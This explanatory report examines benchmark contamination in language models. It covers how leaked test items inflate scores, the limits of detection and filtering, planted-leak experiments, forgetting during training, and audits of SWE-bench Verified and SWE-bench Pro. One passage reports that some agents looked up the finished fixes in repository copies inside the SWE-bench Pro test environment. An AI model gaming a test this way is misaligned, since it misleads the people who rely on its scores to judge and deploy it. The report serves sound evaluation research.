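They estimated the strength of the signal for different kinds of leak by giving a very small model, Pythia 160M, four copies of each leaked question. It was about 1.0 for exact copies, 0.7 for paraphrases, 0.4 for questions with their words shuffled, and zero for answers without the questions. The formula then gives these limits:

| What leaked | Smallest detectable share, 500 items | Smallest detectable share, 2,000 items |
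|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 11% | 6% |
| Paraphrases | 16% | 8% |
| Questions with shuffled words | 25% | 13% |
| Answers only | None | None |

If someone had leaked paraphrases of a tenth of a 500-item test, this audit would probably have missed them. The real limits are likely to be higher, partly because the table assumes an unlimited supply of similar items that the model has not seen. With only 250 such items, the limit for exact copies on a 500-item test rises from 11% to 19%. The formula also overestimated detection rates for small samples. In all nine settings that passed the researchers' checks, audits of the size it recommended detected the leak less often than the intended 80%, and in one setting only 1% of the time.

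An auditor can't calculate e for a closed model, because that requires one set of items the model has definitely seen and another it has definitely not seen. The auditor can easily write unseen items, but only the vendor can confirm which items the model has seen. Shihab and colleagues conclude that without both sets, an outsider can't say how large a leak the audit would have missed.

### What the company can conclude about a vendor's model

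The company is choosing between closed models for its assistant, and can test them only through their replies. Suppose it thinks there is an even chance that a public benchmark leaked into one of them. It runs a completion test that would catch 30% of leaks and give a false alarm 1% of the time. If the model recites hidden wrong options, the probability of a leak rises from 50% to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.30}{0.5 \times 0.30 + 0.5 \times 0.01} \approx 97\%$$

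If the model recites nothing, the probability falls only to 41%. The figures are invented, but in most completion tests, coincidental matches are rare and missed leaks are common. A positive result can therefore be strong evidence that the model saw those items, but it doesn't show how many others leaked or how much the leaks raised the score. It is also no reason to prefer a rival model that passed, since the rival may have seen the same items and be worse at reciting them.

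A vendor can offer better evidence than an outside test. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that records of what the training data contained remain the most reliable basis for claims about a benchmark. The company could ask whether the vendor searched both its pretraining and post-training data, whether the search covered rewordings, and what share of planted copies it found. NVIDIA's report covers most of these points for post-training. If a vendor cites a benchmark in its sales material but can't answer these questions about it, the company has little reason to rely on the score.

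The company can also avoid most of the problem by comparing the models on new questions about its own handbook. It should submit the questions through an account whose conversations the vendor does not use for training. Otherwise they may end up in the next model's training data, and the company would have no good way to find out.

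## How much a leaked test raises a score

A benchmark item can be in a model's training data without changing the model's answer to it. The model may have forgotten the item, or it may have answered it correctly without having seen it. Finding a leak therefore doesn't show how many points the leak added. That number is the exposure effect, the model's score with exposure minus the score of a comparable model without it.

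### A formula for the inflated score

Suppose that a share a of a benchmark's N items leaked. The model answers a share p of the other items correctly and a share q of the leaked ones. It gets (1 − a)Np + aNq items right in total, so its score is

$$S = (1-a)\,p + a\,q$$

If the leaked items are as difficult as the rest, p is also the clean accuracy, which the model would have had without exposure to the test. The exposure effect is then S − p, which equals a(q − p). Suppose 30% of the items leaked (a = 0.30), and the model answers 60% of the unleaked items correctly (p = 0.60) and 95% of the leaked ones (q = 0.95). Its score is 0.42 + 0.285, or 70.5%, and the leak accounts for 10.5 points of it.

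The formula also limits the effect of a leak to a(1 − p), because q can't exceed 1. Suppose one model scores 90% on a public test of employment law and its rivals score 84%. If the model's clean accuracy is also 84%, the leaked share must be at least 6/16, or 37.5%, to produce the extra six points. If a model would score 95% without a leak, a leak can add at most five points.

### Why deleting the leaked items is not enough

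An obvious correction is to delete the items that look leaked and score the model on the rest. Chai and colleagues tried this on a model that they had deliberately trained on MMLU questions, using Min-K% Prob, the detector that looks at a text's most surprising words. At a threshold that wrongly removed 10% of the clean items, it missed about 14% of the leaked ones. With those error rates, a 1,000-item version of the example above comes out as follows:

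| | Items | Items kept | Correct answers among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not leaked | 700 | 630 | 378 |
| Leaked | 300 | 42 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 672 | 418 |

The filtered score is 418/672, or 62.2%. The filter has deleted a third of the test and still leaves 2.2 of the 10.5 points of inflation. For a detector that misses a share m of the leaked items and wrongly removes a share f of the clean ones, the general formula is

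$$S_{\text{filtered}} = \frac{(1-a)(1-f)\,p + a\,m\,q}{(1-a)(1-f) + a\,m}$$

If 60% of the items had leaked, the score would still be 6.6 points too high after filtering with the same detector. A detector no better than chance would remove the same share of clean and leaked items, so the score would stay at 70.5%.

This calculation assumes that the 70 clean items removed by mistake are typical, so that the model would have got 60% of them right. But a detector that looks for unsurprising wording could easily remove simple questions more often than hard ones. The filtered score would be 58.0%, below the clean accuracy, if the model knew the answers to all 70, and 68.4% if it knew none of them.

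Even with a perfect detector, deleting the leaked items gives the wrong clean accuracy if they differ in difficulty from the rest. Suppose the model would have got only 40% of the leaked items right without the leak. Its clean accuracy on the whole test is then 54%, but deleting the leaked items gives 60%. If it would have got 90% of them right, its clean accuracy is 69%, which is much closer to the uncorrected 70.5% than to the filtered 60%. Leaked items may well be easier in practice, since Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have a duplicate in Olmo 3's training data.

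Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, simulated both cases with pairs of models that had the same training, except that one of each pair also saw test items. In tests of 500 items with a leaked share of 30%, deletion worked when the leak was random and failed when the hard items had leaked. One of their alternatives keeps every item but adjusts its mark:

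$$\text{mark} = P(\text{leaked}) \cdot P(\text{correct without the leak}) + \left(1 - P(\text{leaked})\right) \cdot y$$

where y is 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if it did not. A correct answer to an item that is 80% likely to have leaked, and that the model had an even chance of getting right anyway, earns 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1, or 0.6 of a mark.

To obtain those probabilities, Wei and colleagues propose that developers "spike" their training data by deliberately adding some test items at known rates, then use those items to calibrate a detector. Ten such items were enough to calibrate the simplest detectors. But only the developer can do this, and it helps little with items that appeared once in training. For those, the detectors' AUC was between 0.52 and 0.56, compared with at least 0.98 for items that appeared 64 times or more.

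### Creating a leak to measure its effect

Researchers can avoid having to detect a leak by causing it themselves. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) uses 2,048 families of small programming tasks, half database queries and half Python. Each task shows the model an arbitrary key and four possible values for a missing part of a program. Nothing in the task reveals which value belongs to the key, so a model that has not seen the answer can only guess, with a 25% chance of being right. Software inserts the chosen value into the program and runs it on hidden data to check whether it works.

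For each model and type of task, Singh trained two adapters (small additions to a model's weights), each on the answers to a different half of the tasks. Every task therefore had one adapter that had seen its answer and one that had not, and subtracting their scores on that task cancels out its difficulty. Singh averaged these differences over the tasks, using 589,824 answers in all.

| Model and task type | Unexposed | Exposed | Gain in points | Gain on paraphrased tasks | Gain with tables or fields renamed |
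|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, database queries | 24.8% | 28.1% | 3.22 | 3.21 | 3.28 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.7% | 31.9% | 7.20 | 7.50 | 2.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B, database queries | 25.0% | 35.7% | 10.66 | 10.31 | 5.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 25.0% | 29.2% | 4.26 | 4.09 | 4.51 |

All the gains are larger than chance would explain, but they are small compared with the 75 points available. If the models guessed whenever they did not remember, they recalled only about 4% to 14% of the answers, even though the exposed adapter had trained on each answer 32 times in each of two formats. The exact sizes of the gains also depend on adapter strength and sampling randomness, which differed from row to row.

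The paraphrased tasks kept the same key, which the model had learned to connect with the answer, so the gains on them are less surprising than they look. Singh also stresses that this was a deliberate exposure after pretraining and doesn't measure the average effect of leaks from the web.

Real test questions can be much easier to memorise. Chai and colleagues mixed MMLU questions into fine-tuning data and measured accuracy on those same questions:

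| Copies of each question | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.1% | 67.0% |
| 1 | 61.7% | 77.5% |
| 3 | 89.2% | 90.5% |
| 5 | 99.5% | 98.1% |

These figures are values of q, the accuracy on leaked items, so a q of 0.95 is realistic for multiple-choice questions that a model was trained on several times late in its training. On tests that need long solutions, q can be far lower. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on data that included three copies of six whole benchmarks, mostly of difficult mathematics. Although every item had leaked, the average score rose by 10.8 points, from 42.5% to 53.3%. Fine-tuning on 1.2 million clean examples instead gave 61.2%.

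### When the unleaked items gain too

The inflation formula assumes that a leak leaves the model's accuracy on the other items unchanged. Spiesberger and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Olmo 3 on exact copies or reworded duplicates of half the items in each of three benchmarks. They then tested the model on both halves and on a related "control" benchmark. Where they tried several kinds of rewording, the table gives the range.

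| Benchmark and training | Leaked half | Other half | Control benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (murder mysteries), no fine-tuning | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| MuSR, exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| MuSR, reworded | 85.7–87.5% | 86.0–87.9% | 28.3–29.8% |
| MBPP (Python exercises), no fine-tuning | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| MBPP, exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| MBPP, reworded | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |
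| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles), no fine-tuning | – | 36.9% | 50.1% |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic, reworded | 28.0–39.2% | 28.4–36.8% | 49.3–50.7% |

On MuSR, an auditor with a perfect detector could remove the entire leaked half and still measure 87.3% accuracy, about 21 points above the original. Comparing the two halves would put the effect of the leak at less than one point. Filtering can't correct this inflation because no clean items are left.

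The gains seldom carried over to the control benchmarks, but the control for MuSR was too hard for Olmo 3, and the one for ZebraLogic tests science instead of logic. Training on the reworded exercises raised the score on HumanEval, the best-matched of the three controls, by almost 12 points. Training on texts that only resembled the MuSR mysteries barely changed accuracy, so the gains came from the duplicates, not the topic alone. However, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the reasoning that accompanied the answers, so Olmo 3 may also have gained from imitating a stronger model.

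The researchers then tested a more realistic level of contamination. They replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples with reworded mysteries, four for each of 125 test items. After ten passes through the data, accuracy on the other 125 items was higher than after the same training without the mysteries, by 11.4 points for Olmo 3, 9.9 for Qwen3 and 11.4 for Qwen3.5. Part of Olmo 3's gap arose because accuracy without the mysteries fell from 57.4% after five passes to 51.0% after ten. At five passes, Olmo 3 showed no gain on those items.

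Spiesberger and colleagues based the dose of four duplicates per 10,000 examples on their findings for MBPP, not MuSR. The experiment is therefore a better guide to benchmarks made up of common tasks than to MuSR.

### Tests that need a written solution

A faint memory of a test question may be enough for a model to choose correctly among four options, but a written solution can require it to produce hundreds of tokens. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, studied contamination of written solutions with MATH, a set of competition problems with worked solutions. They pretrained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters on web text that included between 0 and 3,162 copies of the 5,000 test problems.

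Models trained on ten or fewer copies of the test scored about as badly as models that had never seen it. At around 100 copies, scores were close to the maximum. The same number of copies raised the scores of larger models more. But when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers in them, scores fell back to nearly zero, so these models had memorised solutions without learning any mathematics.

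A single copy did detectably change the models' probabilities. Schaeffer and colleagues measured the average loss per token on the reference solutions, which is lower when a model gives those tokens higher probabilities. They then fitted a curve to estimate how low the loss could go with clean data and unlimited computing power. Almost all the models that had seen one copy were below that estimate, though it depends on extending the curve far beyond the models in the study. Still, a detector that uses probabilities could correctly flag these models even though the leak had hardly changed their scores.

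Scores that rest on memorised solutions are sensitive to temperature, the setting that controls how often the software picks a less likely token. At zero it always picks the likeliest. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of models that had seen ten copies or fewer, but cut those of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40. The reason is that one unlucky token can take the model off the memorised path. If ℓₜ is the model's surprise at token t of the solution, the chance of reproducing all T tokens is

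$$P(T) = \exp\left(-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t\right)$$

If surprise stays at 0.01 per token, the model completes a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token solution 2% of the time. After the model trains on very many copies, surprise falls so fast along the solution that its total levels off, and length hardly matters. In the largest model, with 316 copies, raising the temperature to 1 cut accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400 tokens.

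Schaeffer and colleagues call high temperature a "truth serum" for this reason. Raising the temperature would probably work less well on a leading model, which might solve the problem another way after a wrong token, or might have memorized only the final answer and generate its own steps to reach it. Models with 344 million parameters can't do either on competition mathematics.

### Why leaks can fade

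Further training on fresh text weakened the effect in these experiments, and Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues found in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) that it can make the effect disappear. They measured training length against the Chinchilla rule, which recommends about 20 training tokens per parameter. A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained for the recommended length, scored 52.1% on multiple-choice questions it had not seen, 67.6% on questions that appeared four times in its training data, and 95.4% on those that appeared 144 times.

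Longer training reduced the gain from leaked questions. In a smaller model with 124 million parameters, 12 copies raised the score by 18 points when training ran for twice the Chinchilla length, but had no measurable effect at 15 times the Chinchilla length. In another run, the researchers added the leaked questions early and then trained on clean text for five more Chinchilla lengths. By then the model did no better on questions it had seen 144 times than on new ones. OLMo 7B, a larger model, gained an average of 17 points from four copies of four benchmarks, then lost 87% of that gain after 13% of its remaining training.

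Part of the explanation is weight decay, a standard setting that shrinks all the weights slightly at every training step. An update made at step t₁ has shrunk by step t₂ to a fraction

$$w = \prod_{i=t_1+1}^{t_2} (1 - \gamma_i \lambda)$$

where γᵢ is the learning rate at step i and λ is the strength of the decay. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay of 0.1, about 5% of the update remains after 100,000 steps. The models forgot test questions faster than this formula predicts. Bordt and colleagues used it to estimate that Llama 3 405B, one of Meta's largest models, had probably forgotten the first 10% of its training data. This is an indirect estimate, because an early update also influences every later one.

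Forgetting depends on continued training on new text. When the researchers kept training on the same 100 million tokens after the leak, some of the effect remained. Models also remembered questions best when the copies were spread evenly through training, which is roughly how a popular test posted on many websites would appear. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the forgetting experiment on an OLMo-2 model. The effect of 144 copies was smaller after five more Chinchilla lengths of training but still statistically significant, so models don't always forget leaked questions completely.

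*The Contamination Paradox*, a workshop paper, argues that a leak has a large effect in some experiments and a negligible one in others because memorisation depends on the model's capacity and incentive. Capacity is the model's number of parameters, and incentive is how much of the total training loss it can eliminate by memorising the test. The incentive grows with more copies of the test and shrinks with more of other text. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) support the part about incentive. Their models trained on 100 billion tokens memorised the same inserted text more strongly than those trained on 500 billion.

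The MATH test is about 1.4 million tokens long, so 100 copies made up 2% of the 6.9 billion tokens on which Schaeffer's largest model trained. The same share of a 10-trillion-token training run would be about 145,000 copies. A much larger model would need a smaller share for the same rise in score, because it has more capacity, but nobody has measured how much smaller at that scale.

### Which experiments resemble frontier training

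Developers train leading models on far more data than the Chinchilla rule recommends. Bordt and colleagues report that Llama 3 70B, trained on 15 trillion tokens, used over ten times the recommended amount. A few stray copies of a test early in such a run probably add little to the final score, and the large score gains seen in small models trained on hundreds of copies are a poor guide to the effect in leading models.

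But a leak that has no visible effect on scores at the end of pretraining can still affect them after post-training. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) gave four models of up to 4 billion parameters 25 billion tokens of extra pretraining, with five copies each of two tests, GSM8K (school mathematics) and MBPP (Python programming), in the first 2 billion. By the end, the contaminated models scored about the same as clean ones, so an audit at that point would have missed the leak's effect. After both were trained on the tests' practice questions, with no further leak, a gap of more than 2 points opened in nearly every case, and the largest was 4 points.

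Supervised fine-tuning widened the gap only on the leaked tests. Reinforcement learning also produced a smaller gap on two tests that had not leaked, GSMPlus and HumanEval. Kocyigit and Yildirim take this as a sign that the models had learned something more general. The evidence for mathematics is weaker than it appears, because GSMPlus consists of edited GSM8K questions. The error margins also exclude variation between training runs, which could matter for gaps this small.

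A leak during post-training is more worrying, because the datasets are much smaller. Olmo 3 was trained on 5.9 trillion tokens in pretraining and 45 billion in post-training, so one copy of a test makes up a share of the post-training data about 130 times as large. Little new text follows to dilute it, and developers often train on fine-tuning data more than once. The results of Chai and of Spiesberger come closest to this situation, with gains of ten points or more from a few copies or rewordings. Both used models with only a few billion parameters, so their results can't be used to correct a leading model's score. They do suggest that a vendor with limited resources should check post-training data first. This makes NVIDIA's decision to search only the post-training data of Nemotron 3.5 easier to defend, although it leaves open whether post-training revived anything the model had learned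 from the web text.

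## The case of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was the standard coding test in announcements of new models from 2024 to early 2026. Nobody knows how extensively it leaked into training data, whereas researchers in the experiments just described knew the size of the leaks because they caused them.

The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. When users of an open-source project find a fault, they describe it in a post called an issue. A programmer then proposes a fix, called a pull request, and the project's maintainers merge it if they approve. In 2023, researchers collected 2,294 resolved issues from 12 Python projects, including Django, a framework for building websites, and named the collection SWE-bench.

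The model gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and writes a patch (a set of changes to that code). Software then runs two groups of tests that the model never sees. The first group fails on the old code and passes once a patch solves the problem. The second group passes both before and after the original fix, so a failure there means the patch broke something else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

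Many of the original SWE-bench tasks were unfair. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 Python developers checked 1,699 of them, with three developers reviewing each task. They flagged 38% for vague descriptions and 61% for tests that might reject a correct solution. OpenAI discarded the 68% of tasks to which at least one developer had a serious objection and picked 500 of the rest. GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new one.

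SWE-bench Verified scores were easy to take as a measure of software work because a program graded fixes to real faults in real software, but the tasks were narrower than that use suggests. OpenAI's developers judged that 196 of the 500 tasks would take less than 15 minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour. OpenAI also warned at the launch that models trained on internet text had probably already been trained on the tasks. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, describes how the scores spread from launch posts to sales decks and executive briefings. The paper also cites a survey of 100 chief information officers in which outside benchmark scores were a routine input to choosing a model.

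### Tests that reject correct fixes

By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 82 tasks (59.4%).

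In 49 of the 82, the tests were too narrow, meaning they required a detail that wasn't in the description. For example, one task is to change pylint, a tool that checks Python code. Its hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The description never mentions that name, so a patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. In another 26, the tests were too wide. For example, one task comes from a pull request to the mathematics library SymPy that fixed three issues. The task description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three.

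OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model often failed, and a faulty test is one reason for failing, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If their tests rejected every solution, no model could score above 83.6%, which would explain much of the slowdown.

### What the models already knew

GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. OpenAI describes how it solved one of them, a change to Django:

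1. The description doesn't explicitly ask for a parameter named `edit_only`, but the hidden tests require one.
2. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalls that Django added a parameter of that name in about version 4.1 or 4.2.
3. It notices that the code in front of it is a development version of 4.1, and infers that the parameter may not exist yet.
4. It decides to add the parameter, expecting hidden tests to check the new behaviour, and passes.

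OpenAI concluded that the model knew Django's release notes, which describe the change. Like the case reports behind the genetics test, the notes are useful knowledge. They count as contamination only because people read the score as evidence that a model can work out a fix from a description and the code. The wording "not explicitly" means that a lucky guess is possible, but a guess would not explain the version numbers in the model's reasoning.

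To see whether other companies' models had similar knowledge, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 could see the original fix and the tests, and a second model checked that it hadn't given too much away. All three models reproduced details of some tasks, but the published examples are not equally strong:

- GPT-5.2 received a task's number and part of its description, which said that Django shouldn't query the database when a username is missing. It produced the exact condition in the original fix. The hint gave away half of the condition, but the original fix also covers a missing password, which the hint doesn't mention.
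- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and several lines of code from Astropy, an astronomy library, word for word. The fix had deleted those lines, and the question already said what the fix was for. The model could have learned them from any old copy of Astropy.
- Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's number. It described the problem and gave the corrected line of code with its position in the file, which is very hard to explain without exposure to the fix.

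### Two faults with opposite effects

A faulty test lowers the score of a model that can solve the problem, but leaked knowledge can help a model pass it. Suppose that the 82 faulty tasks are impossible without some hidden detail, such as a parameter's name, and that the other 418 are sound. Model A is better at programming but has no leaked knowledge, while Model B has memorized every hidden detail.

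| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems it can solve | 90% | 80% |
| Passes on the 418 sound tasks | 376 | 334 |
| Passes on the 82 faulty tasks | 0 | 66 |
| Score | 75.2% | 80.0% |

The weaker model gets the higher score. Model B's score is still accurate, because the leak only restored the points it would have lost to faulty tests. If an auditor removed its 66 leaked passes, its score would fall to 66.8%, which is much too low. In practice, a model may also remember whole fixes, including fixes to sound tasks, which would make its score too high.

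The audit shows that models had seen benchmark tasks, but it can't be used to calculate a corrected score. The inflation formula requires the share of tasks that leaked and the model's accuracy without the leak, and OpenAI published neither. OpenAI says that models are more likely to solve tasks they have seen, but not by how much. The 31 nearly impossible tasks are worth 6.2 points. The actual inflation could be larger, because memory may also have helped with other tasks, or smaller, because GPT-5.2 might have guessed some of the hidden details.

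Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, come closer to measuring the effect. They first looked for signs that models had seen the tasks before, by giving them a task's number and fragments of its description, without any code. On more than 65% of the tasks, each model supplied details it had not been given, and on more than 18% it supplied parts of the fix or the tests. The larger figure includes correctly naming a file or function, which a model can sometimes infer. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a study in which models named the right file up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench, but also up to 53% on projects outside the benchmark.

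Chen and colleagues then used software to disguise each task. It reworded the issue, renamed files and functions, reordered definitions and rewrote the code around the fault, without changing what the program did. Django's "QuerySet", for example, might become "LedgerSuite". Pass rates fell by 6.0 points (DeepSeek-v4-Flash) to 14.4 points (Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite). The researchers ran Gemini only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of a leak. Rewording the issue alone made almost no difference, but renaming alone lowered the pass rates of three of the models by 6.0 to 7.4 points.

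The disguise might simply make code harder to work with, so the researchers repeated the test with GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks created after the model's release. It solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. This suggests that the disguise does not itself make the tasks harder, but the evidence is weak. If the pass rate had fallen by the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified, the model would have solved 14 or 15 of the disguised tasks, and a test of this size could miss such a small difference by chance.

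Even a perfect control would not separate memory of the test's answers from familiarity with the code, and the drop of 6 to 14 points combines the two. Familiarity is a real skill for work on Django, and a programmer who has used it for years would also slow down if someone renamed everything in it. The distinction matters less for a company whose code no model has seen, because neither kind of knowledge will help there.

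### SWE-bench Pro and the second audit

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified in February and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had released in September 2025. In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) describe 1,865 tasks in three sets. The public set has 731 tasks from projects whose licences they expected to deter companies from training on the code. Another 858 are private, and 276 come from code that Scale AI bought from start-ups. To avoid the fault in the pylint task, people added a list of requirements to each task description and, where necessary, the function names that the tests use.

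OpenAI's probes found less contamination in the new benchmark, and no model could recite a complete fix. But *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) explains that an agent could look up the finished fix during the test, because the public copies of the projects in the test environment could still contain later versions of the code. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in mid-June 2026 because some models had done this. After Artificial Analysis substituted another test, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8.

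In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro, five months after making it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* notes that the best score on the public set had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents reviewed the flagged tasks, with a researcher making the final decision, and this review judged 200 broken (27.4% of all tasks). A separate review, with five engineers per task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's final estimate was about 30%. Nobody reviewed the tasks that the filter had passed, so it could have missed some broken ones. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an independent audit of the whole set that put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%.

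Some of the faults were familiar, such as a task cited by The Decoder whose description asks for one space where the hidden test expects two. Others helped the model, because the tests were too weak to catch an incomplete fix. The engineers judged weak tests to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks. The best model scored 80.3%, or 587 passes, so it must have passed at least 105 of the 249 tasks that the engineers called broken. Weak tests can explain at most about 69 of those passes. For the rest, the model must have met missing or misleading requirements by guessing well, recalling the fix or looking it up.

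Both benchmarks stayed in use after the withdrawals. Morph, a company that sells coding models, has a page titled *SWE-bench Pro* that lists vendor-reported scores of 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified for Claude Fable 5 and 89.9% on SWE-bench Pro for Claude Opus 5.5. The 95.0% is well above 83.6%, the highest possible score if the 82 faulty tasks were truly impossible. Morph also reports that Scale AI released a second version of SWE-bench Pro, with 642 validated public tasks, on 22 September 2026. Ganhotra complains that OpenAI published the findings of both audits but not its verdicts on individual tasks, which others could have used to recalculate old scores on the sound tasks alone.

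### Does a lower score on the newer test measure leakage?

When SWE-bench Pro appeared, the best models scored about 23% on it and over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. The gap of almost 50 points does not show how much of the older score came from leaked answers, because the two tests differed in too many other ways.

SWE-bench Pro's tasks are much larger than those in SWE-bench Verified. Deng and colleagues excluded very small changes, and the original fixes change an average of 107 lines across four files. In SWE-bench Verified, 161 of the 500 tasks need a change of only one or two lines. Even a model with no leaked knowledge would probably score lower on the larger tasks.

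The limits in the harness affected scores about as much as anything in the models did. The first results came from runs that stopped after 50 turns (steps in which the model acts and sees the result) or two dollars of computing. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* later listed runs with up to 250 turns and no cost limit. Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 17.6% to 42.7% on the same public tasks. GPT-5, at its high setting, rose from 25.9% in the limited runs to 41.8% in the main results. The 23.3% from which OpenAI measured the eight-month rise also came from a limited run, so part of that rise came from looser limits.

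Scores also depend on how much instruction the model gets. GPT-5 scored 8.4% under the tighter limits when given only the problem description, compared with 25.9% when it also had the requirements and function names. Most of that difference probably has little to do with programming skill, since the added text mainly specifies what a solution needs to pass the tests.

A better comparison uses the start-ups' private code, which should not be in any model's training data. On Scale AI's leaderboards, as Morph lists them, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 scored 61.5% on public tasks and 51.5% on private ones, a drop of 10 points. GPT-5.4 dropped 15.7 points, from 59.1% to 43.4%. Both models ran in the same harness on both sets. Harder private tasks would lower both models' scores, so only GPT-5.4's extra drop of 5.7 points hints at a leak. The margins of error on the four scores combine to about ±9 points,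 so this difference could easily be chance.

### Would maintainers accept the patches?

A patch can pass the hidden tests and still not be good enough for the project, which would make the score a poor guide to real work even without a leak. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three of the projects reviewed 296 patches by five models released in 2024 and 2025; 265 of the patches had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes and approved only 68%, although the projects had accepted all of them.

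METR adjusted for this strictness by dividing the models' approval rates by 0.68, but the adjusted rates were still 24 points below the benchmark scores on average. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the benchmark. Some patches were rejected only because they were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke other code or did not solve the problem. The 68% figure is based on 47 fixes, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points, which METR's error bars do not include.

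The models had one attempt each and couldn't respond to a reviewer, whereas a human programmer normally would. METR therefore doesn't treat the rejections as evidence of a limit on what the models can do, and it expects better prompting to prevent many of them. Newer models may also do better. But a manager who takes a score of 60% to mean that a model will resolve 60% of the team's issues is expecting too much.

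METR also had the maintainers review failed patches for 27 tasks, and they found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid fix. OpenAI's figure was much higher, at 59.4%, but OpenAI had selected tasks that a strong model kept failing. Most of the failures in METR's small sample may have been bad patches.

The reviews also provide a little evidence about leakage. If the models had passed mainly by reproducing the original fixes from memory, maintainers should have approved their patches about as often as the human ones. Maintainers approved them far less often, so the models probably wrote most of that code themselves. A model could still have remembered a name such as `edit_only` and written the rest of the patch itself.

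## How a leaked test can hide weakness in use

A leaked benchmark does practical harm when it leads someone to deploy a weaker model without noticing. The argument that this happens runs as follows:

1. Exposure to a test raises a model's score on the items it has seen.
2. Most of that gain disappears on the tasks that users bring.
3. Buyers rely on the score when they choose a model.
4. Some buyers therefore deploy models that are weaker than they look, and the weakness stays hidden until users meet it.

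Suppose the company uses scores on a public test of employment law to choose between two models for its assistant. As in the earlier worked example, 30% of the items leaked to Model A, which answers 95% of those correctly, so its score rises from 60% to 70.5%. Model B never saw the test.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the public test | 70.5% | 66% |
| Clean accuracy | 60% | 66% |
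| Failures on 10,000 comparable new questions | 4,000 | 3,400 |

If the company buys the model with the higher score, its employees get 600 extra failures. Let a be the leaked share, q model A's accuracy on leaked items, and p with a subscript each model's clean accuracy. Model A comes out ahead whenever

$$a\,(q - p_A) > p_B - p_A$$

In this example, reversing the ranking takes a leaked share of about 17%. If model B's clean accuracy were only one point higher than model A's, a leaked share of 3% would be enough. Small leaks can therefore reorder models that are nearly equal, though with a one-point gap, choosing the wrong model causes only 100 extra failures in 10,000.

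### A real ranking that a leak may have reversed

The experiments with planted leaks leave little doubt that exposure can raise scores. It is harder to establish whether exposure changes the ranking of real models, and the best evidence comes from *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026). The researchers gave four public base models (pretrained models without post-training) a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing after they had answered. Some then reproduced other questions from the same test word for word, with the answers. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from Baidu, reproduced 96% of the Python problems in HumanEval this way, including a typo in one of them, and 85% of the science questions in OpenBookQA.

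The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked item wrong. ERNIE fell from first place to last. But giving no credit for leaked items is too harsh, because ERNIE would have solved some of them without the leak. Its HumanEval score fell from 100% to under 4%, which can't reflect its real ability. The two middle columns below are calculated from the published averages, assuming that without the leak each model would have kept 80% or 50% of its correct answers to leaked items.

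| Base model | Published average | Keeps 80% | Keeps 50% | Keeps none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 81.8 | 76.9 | 68.6 |
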